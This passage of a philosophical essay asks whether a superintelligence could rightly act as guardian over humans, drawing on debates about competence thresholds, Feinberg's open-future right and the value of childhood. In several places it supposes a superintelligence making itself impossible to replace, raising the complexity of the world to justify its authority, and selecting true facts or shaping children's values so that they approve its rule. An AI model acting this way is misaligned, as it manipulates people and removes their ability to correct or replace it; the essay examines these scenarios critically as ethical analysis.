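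The usual defence of the fixed threshold comes from the philosopher Daniel Wikler, in *Paternalism and the Mildly Retarded* (1979). As Cofnas reports it, Wikler accepted that intelligence varies continuously but argued that any particular task requires only a certain minimum, and that intelligence beyond this minimum doesn't make a person more competent at the task. He thought people of normal intelligence could perform all the tasks that modern society sets its citizens, and concluded that they are equally qualified to run their own lives.

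Cofnas objects that many ordinary adults can't perform these tasks. In the United States' National Adult Literacy Survey, 16 per cent of adults couldn't reliably do document tasks harder than finding the expiry date on a driving licence, and 77 per cent fell below the level needed to work out from a bus timetable how long they would have to wait. In a separate study, 51 of 114 people with diabetes didn't know how to recognise and treat low blood sugar. Cofnas concludes that coercion may sometimes be appropriate to protect less intelligent people from errors of reasoning.

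The survey tested what people can do alone with a piece of paper. Somebody who can't read a timetable can ask the driver or use a phone. The diabetes result is more worrying because people can die from that kind of ignorance, though the obvious remedy is a better explanation. These findings don't support the comparative rule. If they are right, more adults fall below t than Wikler believed. Under the rule of sufficient competence, those adults might need help or even a guardian, but an adult above t would still be free, however clever anyone else was.

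Schrag points out that ability grows continuously, which makes the competence threshold t look arbitrary. The gap between two people also varies continuously, so the cutoff d for that gap is just as arbitrary.

### The cleverer neighbour

At forty, Ines wants to leave a secure job and put her savings into a guesthouse in the mountains. Her competence with money is 70. Her neighbour, a retired actuary, is at 95 and can see that the guesthouse will probably fail. The neighbour may tell her so, but hardly anyone would let the neighbour freeze her bank account. The comparative rule gives the neighbour that authority because of the 25-point gap between them.

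Raising d to 30 in the comparative rule would remove the neighbour's authority over Ines, while a parent at 70 would still have authority over a child at 30, and a superintelligence over everybody. But the parent would lose that authority once the child passed 40. A child at 45 with a parent at 70 has the same gap as Ines and her neighbour, so no value of d can keep the child under her parent and leave Ines free. The difference is that the child is below 50 and Ines isn't, which is a good reason to think that any acceptable rule needs t.

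Freezing the account would still seem wrong if the neighbour were devoted to Ines, impossible to bribe and always at home, so the risk that she is greedy or gets bored doesn't seem to explain why. People formed this intuition by living among other humans, so it may be less reliable about a mind at 1,000. But it is hard to see why a larger gap would justify freezing the account when a smaller one doesn't justify it even slightly.

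The comparison with surgeons doesn't help much either. A surgeon operates on other people, who have a claim to the best care they can reasonably get, whereas Ines isn't providing a service to anyone by living her life.

In *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy*, the legal philosopher Feinberg (1983) separates two things that people call autonomy. One is the capacity to govern oneself, which comes in degrees. The other is the authority to do so, which he compares to a nation's sovereignty and treats as absolute within its boundaries. A state may grant home rule to a region and later revoke it, whereas a sovereign state governs itself by right. In practice, Feinberg remarks, nobody questions that Peru is sovereign, and a better-governed neighbour presumably wouldn't acquire a claim to rule it. Feinberg later accepted Wikler's threshold as the test of who has this authority over themselves.

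Under the comparative rule, Ines's freedom is more like home rule than sovereignty. She has it only while nobody much cleverer is around, and she could lose it the day somebody switched on a superintelligence, even though she hadn't changed. Feinberg admitted that he couldn't demonstrate that people are sovereign. He hoped only that readers would find the idea in their own attitudes, particularly towards themselves.

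Sovereignty over oneself covers the guesthouse but doesn't obviously cover voting. Estlund points out that a voter helps make laws that other people must obey, so she has a weaker claim to be left alone when she votes than in her private life. Nearly everybody accepts some competence threshold for voting, since children can't vote, and Estlund asks what justifies keeping it where it is rather than much higher. Somebody could therefore accept that Ines need only be competent enough to run her own affairs and still want a superintelligence to set interest rates.

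Estlund's own defence of democracy is that basic political arrangements need a justification acceptable to every qualified point of view. If a country gave educated people more votes, others could reasonably suspect that the educated, as a group, had biases that cancelled out their knowledge. People could suspect a superintelligence of the same kind of bias, especially if a single company had trained it. But Estlund leaves open a question that challenges this defence. If the superintelligence really would govern much more justly, how much justice should people give up to satisfy those who wrongly suspect it?

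### When the surroundings raise the threshold

Wikler's threshold depends on what society requires people to do. Someone who can run a small farm might not cope in a city where every purchase involves a contract. So Wikler's claim that normal adults are competent is about adults in a particular kind of society, and it could become false without any change in the adults.

Wikler returned to the subject thirty years later in a chapter called "Paternalism in the Age of Cognitive Enhancement", which Bostrom and Savulescu (2008) summarise in their introduction to the same book, *Human Enhancement Ethics*. Adults with severe or moderate cognitive impairments may today lose the vote, control of their money, or their freedom of movement. Wikler imagines a large population of enhanced people who are as far above today's normal adults as normal adults are above those with such impairments, and asks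 whether they could rightly restrict everybody else in the same way. He distinguishes a relative view of what qualifies someone for full civic status from a threshold view, and tentatively answers yes. In some circumstances, the enhanced might even have a duty to treat normal people paternalistically.

The numerical example shows how a threshold could lead to that answer. Suppose a superintelligence reorganises pensions, medicine and contracts so thoroughly that the competence needed to manage them, t, rises to 90, while d stays at 20. Ines is still at 70, so she is now below t. The gap between her and the superintelligence is still 930, so all three rules give it authority over her. They also give her neighbour authority over her.

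The two rules give different results when the grown child and the parent are both at 70. Under sufficient competence alone, the parent regains authority over the grown child, even though the parent understands the new world no better and also needs a guardian. Under the combined rule, the parent does not regain authority, because there is no gap in competence between them. This is a good reason for Estlund's second condition, which prevents one incompetent person from ruling another merely because the ward is incompetent.

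The rule of sufficient competence therefore protects ordinary adults only while t stays at or below their level, and a guardian that shapes their surroundings can raise t, even without scheming. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* points out that most people think normal adults were entitled to set up democratic institutions that some cognitively disabled adults can't understand. Far more capable beings might claim the same right to introduce arrangements too complicated for ordinary humans to take part in effectively. People might even ask for these arrangements. Most of us would probably want a health system designed by a superintelligence if it doubled everybody's healthy years, even if no human understood it.

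One response is to judge Ines's competence by the demands of the world before the superintelligence changed it. This stops a guardian from creating its own authority, but Ines has to live in the new world, where she may sign something ruinous at 70. A driver who injures a pedestrian has to help her but doesn't gain the right to run her life. Similarly, the superintelligence could owe Ines protection from the complexity it created without gaining authority over her.

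A superintelligence could also lower the threshold again. Cofnas cites a study of American public clinics in which the average patient read at a mid-sixth-grade level, while most of the leaflets required at least an eleventh-grade level. The clinics could rewrite the leaflets rather than conclude that the patients aren't competent to look after their health. This would lower t and leave the decisions with the patients. A superintelligence should be much better at this than a hospital, and it could also raise c by helping people with the hard parts, as Cohen wanted advisers to do for children. If it had easy ways to keep people competent and didn't use them, that would be fairly strong evidence that it wasn't trying to release them.

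Some financial or medical decisions may be too complex for any explanation to be both accurate and short enough for a human to follow. For those decisions, people would have to choose between relying on the superintelligence and doing without what it offers. They could still make that choice themselves, as long as doing without remained a real option.

### When the stakes raise the threshold

Doctors and judges often require more ability for more dangerous decisions. In a case about a patient who refused treatment, an English court said: "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required." By this standard, a patient would need more capacity to refuse life support than to choose between two similar antibiotics. Berens and Kim (2022), in *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*, reviewed 41 publications that take a side on this. Twenty-two supported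 a higher threshold for riskier decisions, twelve supported only requiring better evidence of competence for them, and seven supported neither.

*Difficult Capacity Cases*, an interview study with hospital psychiatrists, describes a patient with anorexia who also had difficulty swallowing. One assessor found that she lacked the capacity to decide what to eat. A speech and language therapist then established that certain foods carried less risk of choking than people had thought, and a psychiatrist found that she did have the capacity. The lower risk could explain the change, since several of the psychiatrists said they set a higher threshold for capacity when more is at stake. But the second assessor may also have judged her differently, and other support may have helped her.

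The main argument for requiring more competence when the risk is higher is that a doctor can err either by obeying an incompetent patient or by overruling a competent one. Obeying an incompetent patient does more damage as the danger grows, so it makes sense to guard against that error more carefully. A moving threshold can also protect people's freedom in small matters. If a single threshold had to be high enough for refusing life support, many people would lose decisions they can make well. *Autonomy, Competence and Non-interference* defends the risk-sensitive standard as a protection against paternalism on similar grounds, arguing that a good account of competence has to leave decisions with everyone who ought to have them.

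Under a superintelligence, the same standard might let people make small decisions but not large ones. If t were 50 for ordinary choices and 80 for choices that risk death, Ines could open her guesthouse but couldn't cross the winter pass. For decisions that might endanger everyone, t could be higher than any human will ever reach, and the standard would then have the same difficulty with catastrophes as the LessWrong proposal.

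Critics think a competence threshold that depends on risk is confused. *The Inadequacy of Incompetence* argues that anyone competent to consent to a treatment must be competent to refuse it, because both decisions require understanding the same information. With a moving threshold, a patient might be competent to accept a life-saving operation, which is the safe choice, but not to refuse it, so she would be free only to agree.

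den Hartogh (2015), in *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?*, accepts this objection but thinks it proves less than critics hope. If someone has the authority to make a decision, her decision stands whatever it is, so nobody can have the authority to say yes without the authority to say no. The risk can still affect which choices she has authority over. A patient might be competent to choose between treatments A, B and C, but not between A, B, C and a much more harmful D. This would suit a superintelligence rather well. It could take the winter pass off the map and leave Ines free to choose among all the other walks, and she would have lost only the one she wanted.

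Schöne-Seifert (2017), in *Patients' Decision-Making Competence*, defends a fixed threshold and worries about hidden paternalism, in which a doctor who thinks a patient shouldn't take a risk can simply find her incompetent to take it. Schöne-Seifert also worries that doctors will credit severely disturbed patients with autonomy whenever little is at stake. A superintelligence that was both guardian and examiner could hide its paternalism even better if it also estimated the danger and set the threshold. Guardians of whole peoples have previously set and judged the tests of their wards' competence.

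The twelve publications that would raise only the required evidence have an advantage here. They keep t at 50 but would require doctors to be surer that a patient has reached it before letting her refuse life support. With human doctors, some writers doubt that this differs in practice from raising t, since borderline patients fail either way. But a superintelligence might be able to measure competence very accurately. If it knew that Ines was at 70, it would have no doubt about her competence, so the danger of the crossing couldn't count against it.

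Den Hartogh would rather drop the threshold and openly weigh the harm, how much the choice matters by the person's own values, how badly overruling her would infringe her autonomy, and how well she can decide. This is more honest, because a superintelligence that closed the path would have to admit that it was overruling a capable woman to keep her alive, instead of declaring her incompetent. But den Hartogh also gives up the orthodox rule that nobody may overrule a competent adult for her own good. Ines would probably be allowed to go because mountains mean so much to her, but someone with a weaker reason for taking the same risk might be stopped.

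### Choosing between the rules

One way to choose between the two rules is to change only the guardian's competence. Suppose Ines is at 70, the threshold is 50, and her neighbour improves overnight from 95 to 1,000. If Ines now has fewer rights, something like the comparative rule must be correct. If her rights are the same, she has only gained a very good reason to ask her neighbour's advice. People who justify authority purely by its results will find it hard to say that her rights are the same, since the neighbour can now prevent far more harm. For Schapiro, authority makes up for a will that the ward doesn't have yet, so she can easily accept that Ines's rights haven't changed.

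Advice of the kind Cohen proposed could narrow the disagreement, because the example so far has measured Ines without any help. If a superintelligence's advice raised her above 980, the superintelligence would have no authority over her even under the comparative rule. How much the advice would help her depends on whether she understands and follows it.

Cofnas reports that between a quarter and a half of patients, depending on the disease and the population, don't take medicine as prescribed. The research he cites attributes this mainly to patients' inability to understand and carry out the instructions, and much less to unwillingness. If that is true more widely, clearer help could achieve much of what coercion would. The dispute would then be mostly about people like Ines at the pass, who understand the odds and want to go anyway. For them, the choice between the two rules depends on whether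 a guardian may prevent a loss that a competent person has knowingly risked.

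## The child's right to an open future, applied to humanity

Both rules depend on how well a ward can decide today. But a child will also make decisions later in life, and adults can close off her options long before she is ready to choose among them. Joel Feinberg's 1980 essay "The Child's Right to an Open Future" sets out what parents owe a child with respect to those later decisions. If humanity has a similar right, a superintelligence could wrong people by closing off their future even while it looked after them well.

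### Rights that adults keep in trust

Feinberg sorted rights by who holds them. Adults and children share A-C rights, such as the right not to be assaulted. Only adults hold A rights, which let people run their own lives, for example by voting or choosing a religion. C rights belong mainly to children. Some exist because children depend on adults for food, shelter and care. Feinberg called the rest rights-in-trust. They resemble A rights, except that the child can't use them yet, and adults have to save them for her until she can.

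A two-month-old baby can't walk, so nobody can stop him from walking down the street. Feinberg pointed out that somebody could still violate his right to do so by cutting off his legs. He thought a very narrow education could similarly violate a child's right to choose her work, years before she was old enough to choose. He called these rights, taken together, the right to an open future.

Parents may have to enforce this right against the child herself. Feinberg held that respecting a child's future autonomy often means refusing what she wants now, because a ten-year-old who quits school closes off options she may want at thirty.

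### The Amish school case

Feinberg tested the idea on *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, a 1972 United States Supreme Court case. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were sixteen, and it convicted some Amish parents who withdrew their children after the eighth grade, at thirteen or fourteen. The Court held that the convictions violated the parents' freedom of religion. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that by insisting on two more years of school, the state would largely influence, if not determine, the children's religious future.

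Murdoch (2014) explains in *Re-defining an Open Future* that Feinberg thought Burger had overlooked what should be the state's reason for keeping a child in school, which is to let her decide her own future, including her religion. Feinberg praised Burger's sensitivity to the parents but thought he showed little concern for the child's interest in choosing a vocation.

It is debatable whether schooling of this kind is neutral. In *He Drew a Circle That Shut Me Out*, Stolzenberg takes seriously the complaint of fundamentalist Christians and other insular communities that exposing children to other ways of life is itself indoctrination, because it teaches them that people choose their way of life, which these communities deny. A superintelligence that guaranteed every child an open future would settle this dispute against such communities everywhere.

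Justice William Douglas thought the Amish children had a right to be heard. He wrote that a child might want to be a pianist, an astronaut or an oceanographer, and would have to break with the Amish to become one. According to Bandman (2001), in *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future*, Feinberg, perhaps surprisingly, sided with Justice Byron White, who joined the majority because two years of school made little difference to the children and might be crucial to the sect's survival. White added that he would have seen the case differently if the parents had refused all schooling.

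Bandman considers this inconsistent, since Feinberg also wrote that education should give a child "as many open opportunities as possible". Bandman doubts that two years are a small matter, because children who leave school at fourteen may never go back. Feinberg would be consistent if he wanted to protect only the most important options. But then he would have to say which options those are, and his essay doesn't give a way to tell.

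### How open a future can be

Claudia Mills argued in 2003 that parents can't avoid steering their children. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights and Obligations of Parents*, Mills prefers to describe options as encouraged or discouraged rather than open or closed, and thinks that encouraging one usually closes others. A girl who practises the violin for four hours a day has little time for gymnastics. Whether a future looks open also depends on the observer. Outsiders notice that an Amish boy won't become a doctor, while his parents see that he can choose between farming, blacksmithing and woodworking. Mills also objects that Feinberg cares more about the child's future life than about her present one.

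Feinberg could accept much of this. He wrote that parents are "permitted and indeed expected" to try to pass on their values, and Murdoch thinks critics overlook this. Murdoch reads him as allowing a religious upbringing as long as the child can choose differently as an adult. But Feinberg also wanted the state to let the largest and most random assortment of influences work on the child, and Murdoch sees no reason to give racist views equal time.

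A better reply is to stop trying to maximise options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a child needs enough autonomy to make reasonable life choices, which requires the ability to think for herself and a range of feasible, valuable options. She doesn't suffer from never having learned the bassoon. This standard permits what the violinist's parents do, provided she also gets a decent general education. It doesn't answer the point about perspective, because somebody still has to decide which options are valuable.

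### Millum's case against the right

The philosopher Joseph Millum, in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, finds this moderate version plausible but denies that Feinberg's argument supports it. Feinberg seems to offer a method for working out what adults owe to children. We start with a right that competent adults have, such as freedom of religion, and list the choices it protects. We then work out which capacities, skills and options people need to make those choices, and no one may close these off during childhood. The method is attractive because people agree about adults' rights far more than about children's. However, it gives no reason to protect some options and not others, so it protects them all.

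Millum thinks the results are absurd. He imagines a father, Graeme, who turns down a free baptism for his baby daughter in a sect that admits only people baptised in infancy. He also imagines a mother, Shamina, who takes a job in another city, where her musical son's new school has no music lessons and teaches one fewer language. Both parents have closed off an option for their child, but hardly anyone would say they violated their children's rights.

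Millum also finds the example of the baby's legs misleading. Cutting them off would be wrong even if the baby were never going to walk, because he already has a right not to be mutilated. The baby would also lose a capacity, whereas most disputes about upbringing are about which options a child will have. A right to develop a capacity doesn't guarantee particular chances to use it, just as an adult's right to own property doesn't entitle her to any particular property.

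Millum also rejects the idea that if it is wrong for others to make a choice for an adult, it is wrong for them to make it for her when she is a child. Respecting autonomy means respecting what people decide now. If Amitabh agrees today to lend Bailu his pen, she may take it, even if he refused yesterday and would refuse tomorrow.

The pen example may support less than Millum wants, because Amitabh can give an answer today and a baby can't. Suppose parents sign a contract that commits their newborn daughter to work on a neighbour's farm from eighteen to fifty. They do nothing to her body, and the obvious objection is that the choice belongs to the woman she will become. Millum could reply that the contract does no harm until somebody enforces it, and that whoever enforces it will violate a right she has by then. This reply works for anything that can be undone in time. If parents do something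 that can't be, we have to say either that they violated the child's right years in advance, as Feinberg thought, or that they damaged her interests.

Millum (2025), in *No right to an open future*, argues that the child's interests and other, uncontroversial rights support every justified claim made in the name of an open future, and that talk of a separate right only hides what matters. If Millum is right, anyone who claims that a superintelligence wronged humanity by closing an option must explain why that option mattered and to whom.

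### Who would hold such a right

Adults alive today have no rights held in trust, because they already hold their A rights. If a superintelligence stops Ines, who is forty, from crossing the winter pass, it overrides a right she can use now. Calling this an attack on her open future may weaken her complaint, because Feinberg's right allows a guardian to refuse what a ward wants today for the sake of what she might choose later, and Ines may have another forty years of choices if she stays at home. But adults, unlike children, are allowed to risk their own later choices, for example by taking up a dangerous sport.

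Today's children fit Feinberg's description exactly. If a superintelligence took charge in ten years and never gave up control, a girl who is eight now would turn eighteen without the authority over her own life that her parents had at that age. Her parents couldn't agree to this on her behalf, just as they couldn't sign her up for the farm.

Humanity as a whole isn't a growing child, because it has always included adults and has no later stage of life in which it will look back on this one as its youth. Feinberg, in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, held that humans and animals have rights but whole species don't. The comparison also fails because the people restricted wouldn't be the ones who benefit. When Ines's father keeps her off the pass at ten, she misses the walk but grows up to choose for herself. If a superintelligence restricted everyone for three hundred years so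 that later people could choose freely, the people who gave up their choices would be long dead. Mills's complaint about neglecting the child's present would then apply to entire lives.

Future generations fit the comparison with a child better. Feinberg thought that they have rights, and that what we leave our remote descendants is, from their perspective, a matter of justice. Like a baby, they can't choose yet, and people alive now can take away options they would later have had. This supports Kant's rule that one generation may not bind the next. But every generation closes some options for the next. Nobody born today can see a living dodo or grow up speaking Etruscan. A right to keep every option open would forbid nearly everything people do, so defenders of future generations also have to choose which options to protect.

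### Closing options for good

Millum distinguishes between capacities, skills and options. A ban on winter climbing removes an option, and a later government could lift the ban, though perhaps too late for Ines. Skills take longer to recover. If machines performed all surgery for a century, people could relearn it from records and practice, but the first patients would suffer. If a superintelligence altered human brains so that people could no longer weigh reasons, it would destroy a capacity they need to make any choice of their own. Even the weakest version of Feinberg's right, which protects only the development of such capacities, would forbid that.

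A guardian could also permanently close an option without hurting anybody, by making itself impossible to replace. The option to replace the guardian deserves special protection because people may need it to recover other options. For example, a mistaken ban becomes permanent once nobody can overturn it. This is the kind of reason Millum asks for, since it explains why one option matters without treating all options alike.

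A superintelligence might be able to defend its authority by pointing to the mistakes it prevents. Suppose a self-governing humanity had a one in ten chance of wiping itself out each century. Its chance of lasting a thousand years would be 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. A guardian that removed this danger would preserve an enormous number of later choices, much as Ines's father did by keeping her alive. But full self-government includes the power to make a fatal mistake, so nobody could preserve both that and complete safety.

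Feinberg's account puts a condition on this defence, because adults keep a child's options open until she can choose among them herself. A superintelligence that prevented mistakes could therefore claim to be keeping humanity's future open only if people would eventually be free to choose, even badly. If it prevented only extinction, people could already make their own mistakes about schools, money and marriage. The more kinds of mistake it permanently prevented, the fewer choices people would have.

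People also can't list in advance every option they would want to keep. When Douglas mentioned astronauts in 1972, the first person had flown in space only eleven years earlier. Parents in 1900 couldn't have planned for that career, but they could have had their children taught mathematics. Protecting options that nobody has thought of yet means protecting general abilities and the freedom to experiment.

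A superintelligence could probably foresee some of these options, and it could close one without any human noticing. Amish children have neighbours who can see what they are missing, but if a superintelligence managed the whole world, people might have hundreds of careers to choose from and only it would know what it had left out. It might also open far more options than it closed, for instance by giving people centuries of healthy life. Richard Arneson and Ian Shapiro, two other critics of maximising, doubt that anyone can count options definitively, so it would be hard to say whether people had gained overall.

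### The self that later approves

Feinberg noticed a difficulty in his own theory. A grown child needs a self in order to determine her own life, and her upbringing helped make that self. To have made it on her own, she would have needed an earlier self, and so on without end. The same problem affects her good, because parents partly create the interests they are supposed to serve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a child could become any of several adults, each of whom might approve of the upbringing that produced her. The Amish farmer is glad he left school at fourteen, but if he had stayed and become an oceanographer, he might have been glad of that.

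Feinberg answered that the circle isn't completely closed. Even a very young child has inclinations from heredity and her early surroundings. If her parents respect them, she contributes a little to the person she becomes, and her share increases as she grows. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) addresses a similar paradox by suggesting that a person's starting values can depend on the values she is working towards. On both accounts, a person has to do some of the work of forming herself.

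Feinberg's answer is convincing about human parents partly because they aren't very good at shaping people. They can't predict what a lesson will do to a child, and her friends, books and temperament all interfere. A superintelligence might predict these effects well enough to choose which adult she became, and choose one who would approve of its choice. It could appear to respect her inclinations by encouraging whichever ones led where it wanted. The parents Dworkin and Schroeder describe make bets they can lose, but a guardian this skilful could hardly lose such a bet.

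The ward's approval would then be no evidence that the guardian had treated her well. Suppose 80 per cent of children approve of a good upbringing and 40 per cent approve of a bad one. A child's approval then doubles the odds that her upbringing was good. If a guardian can make every child approve of her upbringing, whether it was good or bad, her approval leaves the odds unchanged.

Living by values one endorses isn't enough for an open future. Ebels-Duggan, in *Featured Philosop-her*, points out that Amish parents want their children to live this way too. A superintelligence could bring this about for everyone it raised by giving them values that suited its rule.

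Millum doesn't think Feinberg's theory can rule out shaping a child's preferences. An adult's autonomy rights don't stop other people from influencing what she wants, so influencing a child's wants can't violate in advance the rights she will have as an adult. Whether the influence is wrong depends, in Millum's view, on the method. Hypnotising a man without his consent so that he stops wanting whisky is wrong, but telling him that heavy drinking is linked to cancer isn't. Brainwashing a child is wrong because it damages her ability to think for herself.

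By this standard, a superintelligence may not hypnotise Ines into giving up mountains. But it might know exactly which true stories about avalanches would make her give them up gladly, and on which evenings to tell them. Every conversation would resemble the warning about cancer. Millum describes manipulation as illegitimately controlling someone's decision without coercion, and selecting facts this precisely for their effect looks like control, even when the facts are true. Parents select facts too, but their children often draw a different conclusion.

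People who were already adults when a superintelligence arrived would at first have characters it hadn't shaped. So their opinion of its rule would be better evidence than the opinion of anyone it later raised, but they wouldn't be entitled to accept its rule on behalf of those people.

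## Whether it would be bad never to grow up

A ward's approval may prove nothing, so anyone who thinks permanent childhood is bad has to say what is wrong with the life itself. In *Saplings or Caterpillars?*, Tomlin (2018) imagines Erin, whose carers give her pills that stop her growing up. At fifty-five she is still a child in body and mind, and they look after her well. Many people feel that something has gone badly wrong for her, and the philosopher Loren Lomasky called such a fate "a personal misfortune of the utmost gravity".

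Tomlin also imagines Dane, whose pills turn him into a fully grown man at six. Many people feel sorry for Dane as well as Erin, which is odd. If adulthood is better than childhood, Dane has gained extra years of it, and if childhood is better, Erin is lucky.

### The case against childhood

Sarah Hannan argues in *Why Childhood is Bad for Children* that being a child is regrettable for four reasons. Children reason poorly about what to do, have no settled sense of who they are, need others to dominate them, and are far more vulnerable to adults than adults are to them. Schapiro called childhood a predicament because children lack a will of their own, but Hannan goes further and says that childhood is bad for children overall.

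Someone could accept this without sharing Kant's high regard for self-government. As Gheaus reports the argument, even small children have desires and plans, and guardians who may overrule them will often frustrate both. Being refused is unpleasant even if satisfying a desire has no value in itself when a parent is right to refuse it. A child's good fortune is also fragile. Her happy afternoon might have been miserable if her father had had a terrible day, and Hannan thinks it is worse to have good things so precariously than to have them securely.

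Tomlin adds that small children spend much of their time upset, often about very little. One boy wept because his parents told him that his blue dinosaur was blue. Gheaus replies that adults have learned to hide their misery, so children's more frequent crying is weak evidence that they are unhappier. Tomlin answers that if crying makes children seem more miserable than they are, laughter may also make them seem happier than they are.

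In *Who do you think you are?* (Bacon and O'Riordan 2023), 63 per cent of the children asked said they would rather be a child than an adult. They mostly disliked the restrictions placed on them, but also saw these as a sign that adults cared. The children had no experience of adulthood, and adults, who have experienced both, may be unreliable judges of childhood. Tomlin remembers being frightened at four when his father shaved off his beard, but finds that he can think about it only with an adult's concepts.

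### What children have that adults lose

In *The Intrinsic Goods of Childhood*, Brennan objects to measuring childhood by what it contributes to adult life. Doctors and parents, for example, often justify a child's treatment by her future health and give little weight to how she feels now. Brennan thinks childhood has goods of its own, including trust, time and play. Gheaus collects other suggested goods in *“Let them be children”?*. Colin Macleod emphasises the vivid imagination that gives children rich fantasy lives, and Brighouse and Swift emphasise a trusting intimacy that adults don't find with one another.

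Part of the explanation may be biological. Gheaus (2015), in *Unfinished Adults and Defective Children*, draws on Gopnik's work on the prefrontal cortex, which helps adults ignore whatever is irrelevant to the task. Children's prefrontal cortex is still developing, so they are worse at finishing things but better at learning and at considering wild possibilities. One child, for example, asked what the Big Bang had happened in. Gheaus argues that most people are more philosophical and more artistic as children than they ever are again, and that this is valuable even if they produce nothing of note.

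*Module 2* (2025), a set of university course notes, lists Hannan's three replies. Hannan argues that each supposed good of childhood either isn't good, is also found in adult life, or isn't enough to outweigh what is bad about childhood. For instance, Hannan thinks fantasy play is good at any age and carefreeness is bad at any age.

The third reply is the hardest to assess, because nobody knows how to weigh imagination against domination. The second gets surprising support from *The ‘Intrinsic Goods of Childhood’ and the Just Society* (2015), where Gheaus agrees that the goods of childhood are good for adults too, and that many adults could have more of them, though children get them more easily.

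### How well a life goes and what it is owed

Tomlin thinks this debate often confuses how well a life goes for the person living it with that person's importance or moral status. If Jimmy is happy, rich and healthy and Jen is none of these, his life is going better than hers, but she matters just as much. Tomlin reads Schapiro's claim that childhood is a predicament as a claim about status, meaning what children and adults are owed, rather than about whether children's lives go badly.

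Someone could therefore complain that a permanent guardian's wards have poor lives, or that the guardian denies them the standing of people who decide for themselves. Evidence that the wards are flourishing answers only the first complaint. *The Value of Childhood* (Tomlin, 2018) quotes Brighouse and Swift, who allow for the second when they say that people have an interest in respect for their capacity to choose, even where that respect doesn't improve their lives.

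Tomlin argues that whether it would be bad never to grow up depends on whether children and adults have the same standard of wellbeing. If they do, children are like saplings, smaller and weaker versions of what they will become, and their lives go worse than adults' lives, mainly because adults dominate them. Brooks denied that parents dominate their children, partly because the community limits what parents may do. Tomlin points out that children have no say in setting those limits. If Britain governed France in the interests of the French, supervised by the British parliament, the French would still be dominated.

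Tomlin is more inclined to think that the standards differ. On that view, children are not inferior adults, just as caterpillars are not inferior butterflies. To harm someone is to make her worse off on some scale, and there may be no scale that covers both a child's life and an adult's. Tomlin concludes that Erin's pills and Dane's did not necessarily harm them, which seems to permit keeping people as children.

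He avoids that result by arguing that a good childhood includes getting better at things, and that a child who keeps doing so will eventually become an adult. Erin either learns nothing or loses what she learns with the next pill, so her childhood is bad even by the standards for children. This seems right, and it doesn't depend on adulthood being better than childhood. But it isn't an objection to a guardian whose wards keep learning, such as the man on the lake, who taught his ward to swim very well.

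In *The Value of Childhood*, Tomlin reconsiders a sharp division between children's and adults' wellbeing, since the standard for a person's wellbeing doesn't change overnight. He compares wellbeing to a recording studio's mixing desk, where each slider sets how much a particular good matters. At birth the slider for physical pleasure is at the top and the one for autonomy is at zero. By thirteen the slider for play has come down somewhat and the one for autonomy has risen. If the sliders follow a person's abilities, a superintelligence couldn't lower Ines's need for autonomy at forty merely by treating her as a six-year-old. It would have to change her abilities.

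### Whether to skip childhood

To test whether childhood matters for its own sake, Brennan imagined a pill that turns a newborn into the adult she would have become, and asked whether taking it would be good for her. In Gheaus's version, the pill replaces a reasonably good childhood with an equal period of reasonably good adulthood, so she loses no years of life. Gheaus would still refuse the pill, partly because experimenting is valuable in itself. For example, someone who has tried several jobs before settling on a career has had a fuller working life, even if the early jobs taught her nothing useful.

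Tomlin is less sure, and asks whether people who had always lived entirely as adults would want a pill that gave them a child's abilities for their last ten years. We spend billions fighting illnesses that do something similar. But the order may matter. Some philosophers think a life that starts badly and improves is better than one with the same good and bad years in reverse, so they could welcome ten childlike years at the beginning but dread them at the end.

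Daniel Weinstock, in *On the Complementarity of the Ages of Life*, treats the test as a problem for Schapiro. If childhood is only a condition to escape from, instant adulthood looks desirable. Pointing to the joys of play won't persuade a Kantian otherwise, because it assumes a view of value that Schapiro doesn't share. Weinstock instead starts from what Schapiro wants adults to be. An adult must endorse her own character and be able to put into words the principles that make it up. Weinstock argues that nobody could acquire this in an instant, because childhood is when people work to make a character their own.

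On this view the ages of life complement each other, which explains why people feel sorry for both of Tomlin's characters. Dane has an adult's principles, but he got them from a pill instead of working them out himself. Erin is stuck in the predicament without ever reaching what it is meant to lead to.

Tomlin credits Hannan with a good objection, that the work may be necessary because children are new to the world rather than because they have children's minds. An adult who arrived on Earth yesterday would also have to find out what she cared about, and she might do it faster than a toddler. If so, Weinstock has shown that people need time to form themselves, but not that they need to be children to do it. Even this weaker conclusion would count against a superintelligence that offered people a finished character, however wise.

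### A happy childhood without end

Now suppose someone offers a six-year-old girl eighty more years of happy childhood. Her carers will never tire of her or die. Her friends will stay children too, so they won't leave her behind as Erin's friends did. If someone refused the offer on her behalf, would she lose anything?

If only pleasure matters, growing up might leave a permanent child much worse off, since she may enjoy herself more than most adults do. Mill, who thought some pleasures better in kind than others, would object that she will never properly appreciate great music. If a good life means getting what one wants, she again does well, because her wants are simple. She does badly on this view only if the desires that count must be stable and considered.

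Theories of achievement divide in a similar way. People who value discoveries and masterpieces will think that someone who never grows up has lost nearly everything. But on Gwen Bradford's account, which Gheaus uses, an achievement is valuable because the person fully uses their human capacities, whatever the result. Gheaus suggests that children do this more easily than adults.

A different worry is that her life wouldn't improve over time. Suppose endless childhood is worth 6 points a year, so eighty years total 480. An ordinary life with twenty years at 3 and sixty at 7 also totals 480. Someone who only adds up the years will be indifferent between the two lives, while someone who also cares about improvement will prefer the ordinary one. But if endless childhood were worth 8 points a year, it would total 640, and the second person would have to decide whether improvement is worth 160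 points. This question matters because a superintelligence might be able to make childhood that pleasant.

Gheaus thinks the best life has a variety of goods, including some that come more easily to children and some that come more easily to adults. A girl who never grew up would have a life well worth living, and it would not be a tragedy, but she would probably miss out on something. Gheaus compares choosing between lifelong childhood and instant adulthood to choosing between becoming an artist and becoming a doctor. A person could reasonably choose either, unless one option was much more valuable.

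This view is more favorable to endless childhood than Lomasky's, but it may still be too favorable. Both Gheaus and Tomlin notice that some of childhood's attractions come from being new to the world. A sense of limitless possibility is hard to keep after seventy years in which none of the possibilities has been realized. Her carers could make the world new to her again by wiping her memory, but then she would lose the progress that Tomlin thinks a good childhood needs.

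People who value authority over oneself would call her life a loss for another reason. She never becomes able to run her own life, so she never has the standing that comes with that ability. They could hold this view even if she never felt that anything was missing.

### Playing without a guardian

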